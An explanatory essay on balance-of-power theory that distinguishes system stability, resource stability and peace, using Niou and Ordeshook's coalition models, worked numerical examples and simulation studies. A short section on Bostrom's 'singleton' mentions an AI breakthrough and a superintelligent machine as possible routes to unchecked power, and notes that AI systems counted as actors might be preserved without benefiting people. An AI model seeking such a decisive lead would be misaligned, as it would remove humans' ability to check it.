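# System stability, resource stability and peace as separate goals of a balance of power

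## Three meanings of a stable balance of power

A balance of power is a distribution of strength among independent states in which no single state can dominate the rest. The phrase also refers to the policy of preserving this distribution, by which states arm, form alliances or go to war when one of them grows too strong. The Florentine writer Bernardo Rucellai introduced the expression to historical writing in his account of France's 1494 invasion of Italy, and by 1713 the diplomats who drew up the Treaty of Utrecht appealed to it by name. European governments cited it as a reason for their coalitions against Louis XIV and, a century later, against Napoleon.

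Theorists usually assume that the balance of power operates under anarchy, which here means the absence of any authority above the states, not disorder. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, an article on Europe's future after the Cold War, argues that states under anarchy have little room to trust one another, because a state that misplaces its trust may never recover, and that each must see to its own survival, because nobody else will. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *The Balance of Power*, give a definition better suited to mathematical models. They call a system anarchic when every restraint on the actors is endogenous, meaning that it results from the actors' own choices. A treaty in such a system lasts as long as its signatories find it worth keeping.

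*The "Balance of Power" System* (Schroeder, 1975) gives the traditional case for a balance of power, which is that where independent states live close to one another, working for an equilibrium of power is the best way both to prevent violent conflict and to protect each state's independence. These two goals can conflict. States have often protected their independence by fighting, and a state may no longer exist by the end of a long peace. Writers who call a balance stable may mean that it achieves either goal, or something else, so it is easy to mistake a difference in what they are measuring for a disagreement about the facts.

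### What authors have meant by stability

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, asked whether a system of many powers (multipolar) is more stable than a system of two (bipolar). They define stability broadly, as the probability that the system keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive and that no large-scale war occurs. For an individual state, stability is the probability of staying independent and territorially intact without much risk of having to fight for survival. The definition is lenient, because a system can lose a small member or have small wars and still count as stable.

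Their main argument is that a state with more rivals has less attention for each. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a world of two powers has one pair and a world of five has ten. A state with one rival can give it full attention, while a state with four can give each a quarter on average. If a state must devote some minimum share of its attention to a rival before it drifts towards war, adding powers should make war rarer. Yet Deutsch and Singer also conceded that multipolar systems run on balance-of-power rules destroy themselves in the long run. For historical data they pointed to Arnold Toynbee's count of the Italian city-states, which fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They still judged a tight bipolar system less stable than a multipolar one. But the attention argument is about war, while the city-states are evidence about survival. A single probability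 that covers both peace and survival can hide the fact that one is improving while the other gets worse.

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) uses a much narrower test. A system is stable if it remains anarchic and the number of great powers does not change in a way that matters. War affects stability only if it changes that number, and the fate of small states does not affect it at all. Even a great power can lose its rank without making the system unstable, if another state replaces it.

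Mearsheimer, also a realist, defines stability as "the absence of wars and major crises" and treats the number of powers as a cause of stability, not as part of its definition. He predicted that a Europe of several powers would be more violent than the divided Europe of the Cold War, which is close to the opposite of what Deutsch and Singer expected from multipolarity. Both sides are making a claim about how often states fight, so clarifying the definitions does not resolve the dispute. The peace after 1945 does not resolve it either. Mearsheimer credits that peace to bipolarity, the rough military equality of the two superpowers and nuclear weapons, and he admits that he cannot say precisely how much each contributed. Deutsch and Singer had explicitly set aside the effect of radical changes in weapons.

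The best guide to the older European theory is Gulick's *Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (1955). In Gulick's reconstruction, the theory's basic aim was the survival of independent states. Statesmen tried to preserve the state system as a whole because that was the best way to preserve their own state, and they tried to stop any one state from becoming preponderant. Gulick lists war among their means, along with alliances, intervention, coalitions and "reciprocal compensation", the practice of letting other states make matching gains whenever one of them acquires territory. A statesman who followed these rules would accept a war to save a threatened state's independence, and would redraw borders quite freely so long as the gains were even.

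### System stability and resource stability

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, distinguish two forms of stability. In one, no nation's existence is under threat, and in the other, no nation's resources are. In their 1989 book with Rose, they name these system stability and resource stability. System stability holds when no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. Resource stability holds when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others. For actors of any kind, not only states, a system is stable when nobody can eliminate an actor against its will, and its resources are stable when no actor or coalition can change their distribution by force or bargaining.

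Peace, the absence of war between the actors, is neither of these. It is also compatible with a good deal of unpleasantness: a state that gives up a province under threat has kept the peace in this sense. (Mearsheimer's standard is stricter, since he counts major crises as well as wars.)

All three goals appear in the quotations that open Niou and colleagues' chapters. *System stability and the balance of power* opens with Quincy Wright's 1942 description, in which the balance keeps every state convinced that aggression would meet an invincible combination of the others. If that works, there is no war. *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability* quotes George Quester, who describes a war that has already begun, in which uninvolved powers join the losing side so that no victor can absorb the loser and become a colossus. This protects survival but makes the war larger. The chapter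 also quotes Arthur Burns, who read the classic theory as a hypothesis that power politics among more than two powers tends towards an equilibrium that only changes from outside politics can upset. His reading comes nearest to resource stability.

Niou and Ordeshook make these ideas exact in a model with very few parts. An actor is any unit that holds resources and can fight or ally; in their work the actors are states. Resources, written *r*, are a single quantity, which *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* describes as infinitely divisible. States want as much of it as they can get, and they use it to overcome adversaries. The sum over all actors is *R*. The only explicit rule is that any actor can overcome a weaker one. Leaders put their country's survival ahead of gaining resources, and before they join an attack or an alliance they work out what situation it will leave them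 in.

Representing power as a single number is the boldest of these simplifications, because population, money and military technology do not convert into one another at a fixed rate, and governments misjudge each other's strength. The classical practitioners made the same assumption, perhaps with better reason. Gulick thought that a statesman in 1750 or 1815 who knew the size of a foreign army, its commanders and the wealth of its ruler could probably estimate that state's power better than anyone could estimate a state's power in the 1950s.

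### The vocabulary of coalitions

Let the total *R* be 300, so that half is 150. Three actors, A, B and C, hold 120, 100 and 80.

A winning coalition is a group that holds more than half of all resources, which here means more than 150. Any two of these actors form one: A and B have 220, A and C have 200, and B and C have 180. Each pair is a minimal winning coalition, because it would no longer win if either member left. The group of all three also wins, but it is not minimal, because any one actor could leave and the other two would still win. An actor that belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition is called an essential actor. All three are essential, including C, the weakest.

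A small actor can be inessential, though not every small actor is. Suppose four actors, A, B, C and D, hold 100, 90, 80 and 30. Any two of the larger three have more than 150, half the total, while D and any one of them have less. Every winning coalition that includes D would therefore win without it. D is inessential, so it has little to offer in return for protection when two of the others decide to divide its holdings. In Niou and Ordeshook's theorem on survival, whether an actor survives depends on whether it is essential.

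The predominant actor, at the other end of the scale, holds more than half of the total. If A holds 160, B 80 and C 60, A outweighs B and C combined and can absorb them both. If A holds exactly 150, B 90 and C 60, A is only near-predominant. B and C together can match A, but neither side can beat the other. Among three or more actors, the only distributions that stay unchanged are those in which one actor holds exactly half.

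Growth can lead to a preventive war, which an actor starts to stop a future loss of relative power. For example, A may hold 140, B 90 and C 70, with everybody expecting A to grow to 170 while the others stay the same. B and C together hold 160 today and could defeat A. Once A has grown, it will hold more than half of the total of 330, and B and C will no longer be able to defeat it. If they attack now because of this expected loss, they start a preventive war.

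### What counts as elimination

In the model, an actor is eliminated when its resources reach zero. It is less clear when an actor in history has been eliminated, and whether a system counts as stable can depend on how one decides this.

In the plainest sense, a balance of power is unstable when states lose their sovereignty. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795, after Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided it among themselves in three partitions, but the balance among those three powers survived. Eighteenth-century Europe was therefore unstable if every sovereign state counts, but not necessarily if only the great powers do.

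Waltz's test depends on whether a state loses its great-power rank, which can happen even if it stays fully sovereign. When Mearsheimer imagined Europe after the superpowers withdrew, he expected the Soviet Union to lose its superpower status but remain one of five major European powers.

A regime can also fall while the state survives. The allies who defeated Napoleon removed him from the throne but left France a great power. Niou and colleagues do not separate the two when they write, in *Resource stability and the balance of power*, that their analysis of system stability deals with sovereignty and the survival of regimes. The difference matters to decision-makers because a ruler who expects to lose his throne has much the same reason to fight on as one who expects to lose his country, and he may well judge the system unstable when his neighbours' foreign ministries do not.

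### How the three goals are related

If no economy is growing, resource stability implies system stability. Eliminating an actor means taking all its resources, which changes the distribution, and under resource stability nobody can force such a change. The later article *Balance of Power and System Stability* includes this implication in its definition of resource stability, which requires that all states can guarantee both their continued existence and their current level of resources.

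System stability does not imply resource stability. In the earlier example, where A, B and C hold 120, 100 and 80, B and C can threaten A with their combined 180. A can split the pair and survive by ceding part of its holdings to one of them, but it ends up poorer. Every actor can therefore be safe from elimination even though any of them could be forced to give up resources in this way.

Even the first implication may not hold once economies grow. The definition in the 1989 book allows holdings to change through unequal growth, which can give one actor more than half of the total. Suppose A holds 150 and its rivals hold 90 and 60. At first, nobody can force a change. If A then grows by a tenth and its rivals do not grow, A holds 165 out of 315, which is more than half, and can absorb them.

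Neither system stability nor resource stability determines whether there will be war. In the basic model, the stronger side always wins, everybody knows which side is stronger, and fighting uses up no resources. A can therefore give up its resources under threat, and the final holdings may be the same as if it had lost them in battle. To predict whether there will be a battle, a theorist has to add something to the model, such as resources used up in fighting or uncertainty about who would win. Peace also doesn't guarantee either form of stability. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 without a battle, and Austria ceased to exist as an independent state.

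Each of the three goals can be met or missed, which gives eight conceivable combinations. The static model rules out the two in which states' resources are secure but their survival is not. The other six all have recognisable examples.

| Actors safe from elimination | Holdings safe from forced change | No war | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | One state with exactly half of all resources, and rivals who have nothing to gain by attacking |
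| Yes | Yes | No | A drawn war that leaves all holdings as they were |
| Yes | No | Yes | Five unequal states that make concessions under threat instead of fighting |
| Yes | No | No | The European great powers, most of which lived through centuries of frequent war |
| No | No | Yes | The Cold War between the superpowers, if the dissolution of the Soviet Union counts as elimination |
| No | No | No | China's Warring States, all of which fell to one of their number, Qin |

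The historical rows are approximate because both forms of stability concern what actors *could* do to one another, and the record contains only what they did. The survival of most European great powers is evidence that nobody was able to eliminate them, but some may have been lucky. The row for a drawn war also requires actors who misjudge their strength, since nobody in the model would start a fight knowing it would bring no gain.

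The goals are logically separate but related in practice. Niou and colleagues say the central thesis of the 1989 book is that there are two types of instability, and they warn that resource instability can itself upset systems and lead to conflict. States that must keep renegotiating their holdings have many chances to miscalculate. The preventive war in the example above shows a different connection, since B and C give up peace to survive.

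### The singleton

A balance of power is also a way to prevent one power from rising above all the others. In discussions of the long-term future and advanced AI, this outcome is usually called a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

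A singleton looks much like a predominant actor that has absorbed all its rivals. An actor with 160 of 300 units can do this, and afterwards no rival remains to threaten it. Bostrom describes one such route to a singleton, in which a single agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology and uses that lead to stop others from catching up.

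The two concepts still differ in several ways, because predominance depends on how much an actor holds, while a singleton depends on who decides. Four states with 100, 90, 80 and 30 units could set up a common authority that overrules them all, creating a singleton even though none of them ever held half of the units. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. He even includes a universal moral code that enforces itself, provided that it leads to coordinated action worldwide. A singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents who pursue their own goals. An actor that conquers all its rivals may still not be a singleton if it cannot suppress revolt at home. Qin, for example, united China in 221 BC, but its dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years.

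A singleton can also come about by agreement. Bostrom thinks that support for one might build up gradually if the world's coordination problems become more pressing, or quickly after a catastrophe; he notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. This possibility is awkward for the theory of the balance, because system stability means only that nobody can eliminate an actor *against its will*. It therefore rules out a singleton that arises by conquest but not one that the actors choose to join. Peace rules out neither. One argument for a singleton is that it might keep the peace better than any balance could, though an argument against it is that a bad government would have no rival to check it.

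Proposals to prevent an AI monopoly by balancing states, companies or AI systems against one another have the same ambiguity. They also leave unclear who counts as an actor, whereas the model makes this clear. If some of the actors are AI systems, a balance could preserve every actor without benefiting the people who live among them.

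## Five unequal states: all survive, but holdings keep changing

Suppose that five states hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units of resources, written (120, 50, 50, 40, 40). The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. State 1 cannot win alone, but it can win with any one partner. The other four can beat it only if they all join, because together they have 180 but any three of them have at most 140. The five minimal winning coalitions are therefore state 1 with each of the others, and the four others together. Every state belongs to at least two of these, so all five are essential.

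In Niou and Ordeshook's 1986 model, all five of these states can guarantee their survival, but none can guarantee that it will keep its current resources.

### The assumptions of the static model

The model is static, which means that no state's strength changes except through what the states do to one another. As before, the larger side always wins at no cost to itself, every state knows what the others hold and want, and survival ranks above gain. The model adds two assumptions about bargaining:

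- Resources are fixed in total and freely transferable. A unit that one state hands to another is worth as much to the new owner as it was to the old one.
- A state that can get the same holdings by bargaining or by fighting will bargain.

Earlier theorists had tried to model international politics as a cooperative game, in which players form coalitions and divide the winnings. Niou and Ordeshook thought these attempts had achieved little. A state that cares only about its winnings will join any coalition that offers it enough, even one that leaves it at the mercy of its partner. The leaders in Niou and Ordeshook's model look ahead, so they limit how much they let a partner gain.

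### One threat and its outcome

In this model, a threat is a winning coalition's proposal to redistribute resources to its members' benefit at the expense of states outside it. A counterthreat is a rival proposal from one or more of the threatened states. To work, it must tempt away enough of the coalition's members that the rest can no longer win. It is viable if the states that made it can still protect themselves against the next threat. The review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991) describes two ways to make a counterthreat. A state can cede resources, which the essay compares to appeasement, or build its own coalition against the attackers, which it compares to ordinary balancing.

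If states 1, 2 and 3 threaten states 4 and 5, the attackers have 220 units against 80. They might propose to take all 80, with 20 going to state 1 and 30 each to states 2 and 3, which would leave (140, 80, 80, 0, 0). None of the three would hold more than half of the total, so none would have to fear being absorbed by a partner.

State 4 has to break this coalition, and state 1 is the only member worth approaching. States 1 and 3 would still have 170 units if state 2 left, but states 2 and 3 would have only 100 if state 1 left. State 4 therefore offers 30 of its 40 units to state 1, which accepts. The holdings become (150, 50, 50, 10, 40).

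State 1 accepts because 150 is better than the 140 it would get from the attack. States 2 and 3 could raise their offer to (150, 75, 75, 0, 0), but they would not go higher, since a partner with more than 150 could absorb them both. State 1 can therefore get at most 150 by fighting, which is what state 4 offers without a fight, and it takes state 4's offer because states are assumed to prefer bargaining. State 4 cedes only 30 units because one more would give state 1 more than half of the total, and state 1 could then take the remaining 9 as well. The matter is settled when state 1 holds exactly 150, because the other four states together can match it but not beat it.

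State 4 survives with a quarter of what it had, while state 5, which faced the same threat, loses nothing. State 5 could just as easily have given up the 30 units, or the two could have given up 15 each, and each would no doubt prefer that the other take the loss. State 4 could also try to shift the loss to one of its attackers. Together with state 1 it has 160 units, enough to threaten states 2, 3 and 5. But each of those three can make state 1 the same offer of 30 units. In the model, it is therefore much clearer who gains from a coalition of this kind than who loses.

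State 1 gains only if it is in the coalition that makes the threat. If the other four unite against it first, they have 180 units to its 120. It can save itself by tempting away any one of them, which would leave the other three too weak, but it might have to give up a great deal. State 1 could end the danger by raising state 2 to exactly half of the total, but it would have to cede 100 units and would fall from first place to last, with holdings of (20, 150, 50, 40, 40). It would do better to invite state 2 into a countercoalition against the other three, if state 2 will agree to terms that take less from state 1. The system is stable because all five states have some way to survive, but the distribution of resources is not, because any of the five could be the one that loses units.

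### Why essential states survive

Niou and Ordeshook's theorem on survival states that a system is stable if and only if every actor in it is essential. The "only if" half is easier to prove.

In a system where no state holds more than half, an inessential state can't buy its safety, as state 4 did, by raising the strongest state to exactly half. Its holdings and those of the strongest state must add up to half or less, because otherwise the two would form a minimal winning coalition and it would be essential. Even if it handed over everything it had, it would at best bring the strongest state up to half, and it would have nothing left. A countercoalition can't protect it either, because any winning coalition it joined would also win without it, so its partners could drop it and divide its holdings among themselves.

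An essential state is in a better position because at least one winning coalition would fail without it. Its partners in that coalition need it to win, which gives it bargaining power. It does not need enough resources to satisfy an attacker on its own. Suppose five states hold 60 units each. Any three of them can win, with 180 out of 300, so all five are essential. If three of them threaten the other two, neither victim can raise an attacker to 150 alone, because that takes 90 units. But the two can do it together by ceding 45 each, and both survive with 15.

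The theorem is narrower than some older claims for the balance of power. Niou and colleagues open their chapter on system stability with Hans Morgenthau's statement that the balance, and policies to preserve it, are both inevitable and "an essential stabilizing factor in a society of sovereign nations". In their model, the states' pursuit of power protects every state under some distributions of resources but eliminates the weak under others, even though the states' motives are the same. A small change in the distribution can be enough to change the outcome.

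### How to check who is essential

Five states can form 31 coalitions and seven can form 127, so listing them all soon becomes tedious. It is quicker to check only the weakest state, by adding up the holdings of each possible group of the other states. The weakest state is essential if at least one of those groups has no more than half of the total but would have more than half with the weakest state's help. If the weakest state is essential, then every other state is too and the whole system is stable, because a stronger state could always take the weakest one's place.

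When the holdings are (120, 80, 60, 40), half of the total is 150. State 1 has 120 on its own and 160 with state 4, so state 4 is essential, and so are the other three. If only state 1's holding changes, falling to 80, the holdings become (80, 80, 60, 40) and half of the total is 130. State 4 and any one of the others have at most 120, which is too little, while any two of the others have at least 140, which is enough. No group needs state 4's help, so it is inessential.

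State 4 has lost its protection although its own holdings have not changed. While state 1 was strong, states 2 and 3 could not beat it without state 4, because their 140 units were fewer than the 160 that states 1 and 4 held together. State 4 could also break up an attack by the other three by giving state 1 units to leave. Once state 1 is down to 80 units, any two of the three attackers can eliminate state 4, so giving one of them units to leave no longer helps. The three larger states can safely divide state 4's 40 units. The eliminations then stop, because none of the three remaining states has more than half the units and any two can beat the third.

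The table applies the same check to several other distributions.

| Holdings | Half of total | A group that needs the weakest state to win | Is the weakest state essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (120, 50, 50, 40, 40) | 150 | State 1, with 120 | Yes |
| (120, 80, 60, 40) | 150 | State 1, with 120 | Yes |
| (100, 80, 60, 40) | 140 | States 2 and 3, with 140 | Yes |
| (99, 80, 60, 40) | 139.5 | None | No |
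| (80, 80, 60, 40) | 130 | None | No |
| (78, 94, 74, 54) | 150 | None | No |
| (75, 75, 75, 75) | 150 | Any two others, with 150 | Yes |

State 4's fate changes when state 1 falls from 100 to 99. The row with (78, 94, 74, 54) is more surprising. It results from (120, 80, 60, 40) when state 1 loses 42 units and each of the others gains 14. The weakest state is now about a third richer, but it has become inessential because it and the strongest state together hold only 148 of the 300 units. Four states with 75 each are all safe, so equality itself isn't the problem. But a coalition that cuts down the strongest state to restore balance may remove the other states' reason to keep the weakest one alive, so a small state should check how the units would be distributed before it joins.

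### Can states really pay their way out?

State 4 saved itself by handing over three quarters of its resources before anybody could interfere. According to Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, this requires that states be able to transfer resources without giving the disappointed attackers a chance to respond. In Wagner's own model, where states can respond to one another's moves, the victim and the attacker that would lose from the deal prefer to join forces against the state trying to profit from it.

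In the five-state example, states 2 and 3 would be the disappointed attackers. Suppose they learn of the deal when state 4 has handed over 15 of the 30 units. State 1 then has 135, and the other four have 165. States 2 and 3 can offer to let state 4 keep what it has left, and states 2 to 5 together can defeat state 1. State 4 would still survive, probably with more than 10 units, but state 1 would not reach 150 and might well lose some of what it started with. The assumption of instant transfer therefore matters less for the claim that state 4 survives than for the claim about who holds what afterwards. Niou and Ordeshook later built a model in which states move in turn and nobody outside the system enforces their agreements, so the theory covers this kind of reply.

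Free transfer also means that nothing is lost on the way, which is implausible for armies, factories or provinces. Suppose that half of whatever state 4 cedes is wasted. State 4 would then have to cede all 40 of its units to bring state 1 up to half of the total. State 1 would gain 20 and hold 140 out of 280, and state 4 would be gone. States 4 and 5 could still both survive if they ceded 20 each. With losses this large, a state that could otherwise save itself alone depends on another victim's willingness to contribute, and that victim may be hoping to contribute nothing.

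The historical record gives little support to this part of the model. *Alliances, balance, and stability* finds no example of a state that appeased an aggressor until it held half of the system's power. Governments that appease usually hope to moderate an aggressor's intentions, but in the model those intentions never change, and a state appeases by making the aggressor stronger. The essay's test case is France, whose capitulation in 1940 did not bring Germany close to half of the system's power. The capitulation of all of Western Europe would not have done so either. Only concessions by the United States or the Soviet Union could have made up the difference, and neither wanted to make them to save France. A countercoalition, the model's other means of defence, restored France's independence after several years of war.

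This is a serious objection to the 150-unit bargain as a description of diplomacy. It weakens the theorem less, since an essential state may also survive because others cannot do without it as a partner. But nobody has to fight if states can protect themselves by transferring resources, whereas if they must rely on countercoalitions, their survival may depend on their allies' willingness to go to war.

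In their static model, Niou and Ordeshook derive the survival of essential states but largely assume peace. The essay objects that it is unclear why states should prefer a peaceful transfer when war costs them nothing. In the example, state 1 can get 150 units either way, and it spares state 4 only because Niou and Ordeshook assume that state 1 would rather not fight. A small cost of fighting would give state 1 a reason to bargain, since it would then get 150 by bargaining and somewhat less by war. This is a plausible repair, and the essay accepts that setting the cost of war at zero simplifies the model without affecting its theoretical results.

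### What happens when states misjudge the numbers

The model leaves very little room for error, because state 4 must cede exactly 30 units. If it cedes 29, state 1 has 149 and the other four have 151, so they can still combine to take resources from it and the threats begin again. If state 4 cedes 31, state 1 can absorb all the others. Ceding exactly 30 also fails if the starting figures are wrong. If everyone believes that state 1 has 120 units but it really has 125, the transfer brings it to 155 out of 305. That is more than half, so state 1 absorbs the other four, including state 4, which ceded the units to save itself.

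A cautious state would therefore cede too little instead of too much. This would make survival safer but leave the distribution open to challenge, so holdings would keep changing through one threat after another. The five states could reach a settled distribution in a single step if they had full information, but with ordinary intelligence reports they would probably keep failing to reach it.

Governments can also misjudge which states are essential. State 4 is safe in (100, 80, 60, 40), but not if state 1 has one unit less. To be sure of its safety, state 4's government would need to know state 1's strength to within one per cent, and the other governments would need to know it too. Otherwise, states 2 and 3 might attack state 4 in the false belief that they didn't need its help. An error could also protect state 4, if they left it alone when it was in fact defenceless.

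The rule that the larger side always wins makes these thresholds sharper than they could be in practice. If a coalition with 51 per cent of the resources won only slightly more than half of its wars, a state's chance of survival would change gradually around each threshold. A state just on the safe side could still be eliminated, and one just on the other side could survive. The theorem would then describe a tendency, which is also the most that a test on real decision-makers could be expected to find.

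### Van Belle's simulation with seven players

Douglas Van Belle ran such a test in his 1998 article *Balance of Power and System Stability*. He had people play seven states in a simulation of international politics under anarchy. Running it over the Internet let him complete a very large number of runs in a fairly short time. The players faced a situation similar to the formal models but much more complex, without the precision and certainty that the mathematics needs. Van Belle presents the simulation as an intermediate step between formal theory and the real world.

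He took four propositions about the distribution of power, the number of actors and stability from the work of Wagner, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, and turned them into five hypotheses he could test on the data. For each run, he compared the distributions of power that arose during play with the number of participants left at the end. He found some clear statistical results when he related two quantities at a time. When he analysed several factors together, he found what he calls "a modest surprise", which he used to suggest further work on both the theory and the evidence. The 1998 results give reason to take the distribution of power seriously as an influence on survival, but they do not confirm an if-and-only-if theorem.

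The design would have made such a confirmation difficult in any case. Van Belle studied the distributions that players happened to produce, so a skilled group of players might have brought about both a favourable distribution and a high number of survivors. He counted the survivors, while system stability concerns whether anybody *could* have been eliminated. And a player who is losing an Internet simulation may take a gamble that no foreign minister would, because he loses only a game if he is eliminated. This last difference affects the assumption that survival ranks above gain. If players care less about survival than states do, a simulation will tend to make the balance of power look less stable than it is.

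A second study with a seven-player simulation, Van Belle's *Regime change and system stability* (2000), found that changes in a state's domestic regime increased the threats to the actors' survival and significantly reduced the chance that the system would remain stable. Van Belle had designed the simulation to isolate the effects of the international system, so there was little reason to expect domestic changes to matter much. Niou and Ordeshook's static model leaves out their influence because it defines a state only by its holdings and goals. In that model, a new ruler with the same 40 units and the same wish to survive is in exactly the same position as the old one. Among human players a change of ruler evidently did matter, possibly because bargains and alliances depend partly on what particular people have come to expect of one another, and a new ruler has to start again.

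## One state with exactly half: the only distribution that stays put

Suppose three states hold 120, 100 and 80 units, and states 1 and 2 threaten to take everything state 3 has. State 3 can save itself as state 4 did in the five-state example, by ceding 30 units to state 1. That leaves (150, 100, 50), and in Niou and Ordeshook's model no state or coalition can change these holdings.

State 1 now has exactly half of the 300 units, so it and the other two together can only match each other. Two attacks remain in which state 1 would have a partner:

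- States 1 and 2 could easily overpower state 3. But if they split its 50 units evenly, state 1 would hold 175 and could go on to absorb state 2. State 2 is safe only if it keeps all 50 units for itself, and then state 1 gets nothing for its trouble.
- States 1 and 3 could take state 2's 100 units. State 3 would be at state 1's mercy if state 1 kept even one of them, and state 1 has no reason to help if it keeps none.

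State 2 is also twice as strong as state 3 and might attack it alone. Niou and Ordeshook exclude this by definition, because only a winning coalition can make a threat in their model, and state 2, with 100 units, is not one. In models without this restriction, (150, 100, 50) does not last.

Niou and Ordeshook's theorem on resource stability generalises the example. In a system of three or more states, the distribution of resources is stable only if one state holds exactly half. The others can divide the rest in any way, so (150, 149, 1) is as stable as (150, 100, 50). Even the state with a single unit is safe, because it and state 1 together hold more than half, which makes it essential.

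With only two states, the condition holds only when they are equal. If each has 150 units, neither can beat the other. If one has 151 and the other 149, the larger absorbs the smaller. Equality doesn't protect the holdings of three states, since any two with 100 units each can together take what they like from the third.

### Bargaining without end

In cooperative game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no coalition is both able and willing to replace.

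If every state has less than half, no distribution is in the core. The others can always combine against any one state, because together they have more than half. They can take a few of its units and divide them so that every attacker gains but stays below half, which means no partner becomes strong enough to overpower the rest. Every state still has less than half in the new distribution, so another coalition can do the same thing again.

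Three states can go round in a circle this way. Suppose they hold (140, 100, 60):

1. States 2 and 3, with 160 units between them, take 80 from state 1 and keep 40 each. The holdings become (60, 140, 100).
2. States 1 and 3, again with 160, do the same to state 2. The holdings become (100, 60, 140).
3. States 1 and 2 do the same to state 3, which brings the holdings back to (140, 100, 60).

After three rounds, each state has been robbed once and is exactly as rich as it was at the start. No state was in danger of elimination, since each could protect itself when its turn came, but none could count on keeping its holdings for more than two rounds. Niou and colleagues open their chapter on resource stability with Robert Keohane's remark that political bargains are "never permanently valid" and William Riker's contrast between economics, where most models reach an equilibrium, and politics,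 where he thought instability could not be removed.

State 1 can end the cycle of renegotiation in the first round by ceding 50 units to state 2 before the attack, which makes the holdings (90, 150, 60). State 1 then keeps 90 units instead of 60, state 2 has 150 instead of 140, and no further bargain is possible. The renegotiation goes on forever only if no state is willing to raise another to exactly half.

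### Buying safety without a guarantor

The cooperative model shows that this exit exists, but not that states would take it if nobody enforced their agreements. In their 1990 article on stability in anarchic systems, Niou and Ordeshook therefore turned to a noncooperative game, which specifies who moves when and in which an agreement holds only if each party still wants to keep it when its turn comes. They asked when a balance of power or collective security protects every state's sovereignty. Under collective security, all states promise to act together against any state that threatens another.

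Both under the balance of power and in the version of the model that Niou and Ordeshook published in 1994, threatened states secure their safety by ceding enough resources to bring the largest state to exactly half of the total. The logic is easiest to follow backwards. Suppose that state 3 has already ceded 30 units and the holdings are (150, 100, 50). Whichever state moves next, it can make no proposal that would both benefit it and find a willing partner. State 3 can foresee this before it cedes the units, so it knows that the transfer will make it safe for good.

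State 1 must get exactly half because only then does state 3 not have to trust anyone. If state 1 stopped at 140 and promised to ask for no more, state 3 would have little reason to believe it, since state 1 would still gain by breaking the promise. At 150, no promise is needed, because state 1 cannot get more even though it would like to.

State 3 gives up more than a third of its resources in this bargain, state 2's resources don't change, and the strongest state becomes stronger. The distribution that stays put is therefore more unequal than the one it replaced, unlike what people usually imagine a "balance" to be.

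Niou and Ordeshook claim only that anarchy yields stability in at least one world, though an abstract one. They liken this world to the "frictionless planes" of introductory physics in the working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990). Their model is a counterexample to the belief that states can never be safe without a government above them.

### One unit short of predominance

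As long as nothing changes, (150, 100, 50) meets all three goals. Every state survives, no state can force a change in holdings, and no state has anything to gain from war. But with one more unit, state 1 could absorb both of the others.

A small difference in growth is enough to close this gap. If state 1 grows by 2 per cent in a year and the others grow by 1 per cent, it will have 153 units to their 151.5. If the rates are reversed, it will have 151.5 to their 153, and the others can combine to take resources from it again. The distribution survives only if state 1 and its rivals as a group grow at exactly the same rate. If each side is equally likely to grow faster, state 1 has about an even chance of becoming predominant within a year.

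Distributions that are not resource stable can be much further from this danger. When three states have 100 units each, a state that outgrows the others by 2 per cent a year needs about 35 years to reach half of the total. If it starts with 120 units against 100 and 80, it needs about 20 years. But if state 3 gives state 1 resources to stop the threats, state 1 reaches half of the total immediately, which is a very poor trade if the main aim is to avoid a singleton.

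Measurement errors are as dangerous here as in the five-state example, where they could make the transfer fail, and state 1 has a reason to encourage them. If it has 152 units, it would like its rivals to believe that it has 150, and they have no sure way to tell the difference.

A defender of the theorem can reply that the other states hold the remaining half, and that state 1 cannot take another unit from any of them while they stand together. This reply has some force, because every one of them is needed for the defence, so none can leave the work to the rest, as a state in a larger and stronger coalition might. Nor will any of them trade away the unit state 1 needs for a majority, because a state that did so would be absorbed along with the rest.

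However, the defence works only if all the other states take part. If state 3 hesitates, mobilises slowly or changes its government at the wrong moment, state 2 faces state 1 alone, with 100 units against 150, and after state 1 wins, nobody can stop it. The defence also protects the others only from seizure and does not stop state 1 from outgrowing them. To prevent that, they would have to defeat it, and their combined 150 units cannot defeat its 150. They could have won a preventive war when state 1 had 140 units, but they have lost that chance by the time it holds exactly half.

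### Can states be guaranteed against any loss?

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, essential states survive but may have to give up resources to do so. Horowitz (2001) goes further in *The Balance of Power* and claims, using a game-theoretic model, that no member of a minimal winning coalition can lose any resources. On this view, (120, 100, 80) is as secure as (150, 100, 50), because each of the three states belongs to two minimal winning coalitions.

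The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about deterrence. Horowitz's strong assumption is that every threatened country must be able to be a crucial partner in a coalition that deters the threat. When states 1 and 2 threaten state 3, for example, state 1 could end the threat by changing sides, and state 3 would be crucial to the new coalition. If the prospect of that coalition deters the attack, state 3 keeps its 80 units. Niou and Ordeshook let state 1 demand resources in return for changing sides, and it demands 30 units.

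Horowitz also considers a weaker assumption, which he regards as the traditional one, that some coalition must be available to deter any threat, whether or not it needs the victim to win. More states are safe under this assumption. In (80, 80, 60, 40), state 4 is inessential, and Niou and Ordeshook expect the others to divide its holdings. On Horowitz's weaker assumption, state 4 would lose nothing, because it needs only a coalition that will stop the attackers, even if that coalition could win without it.

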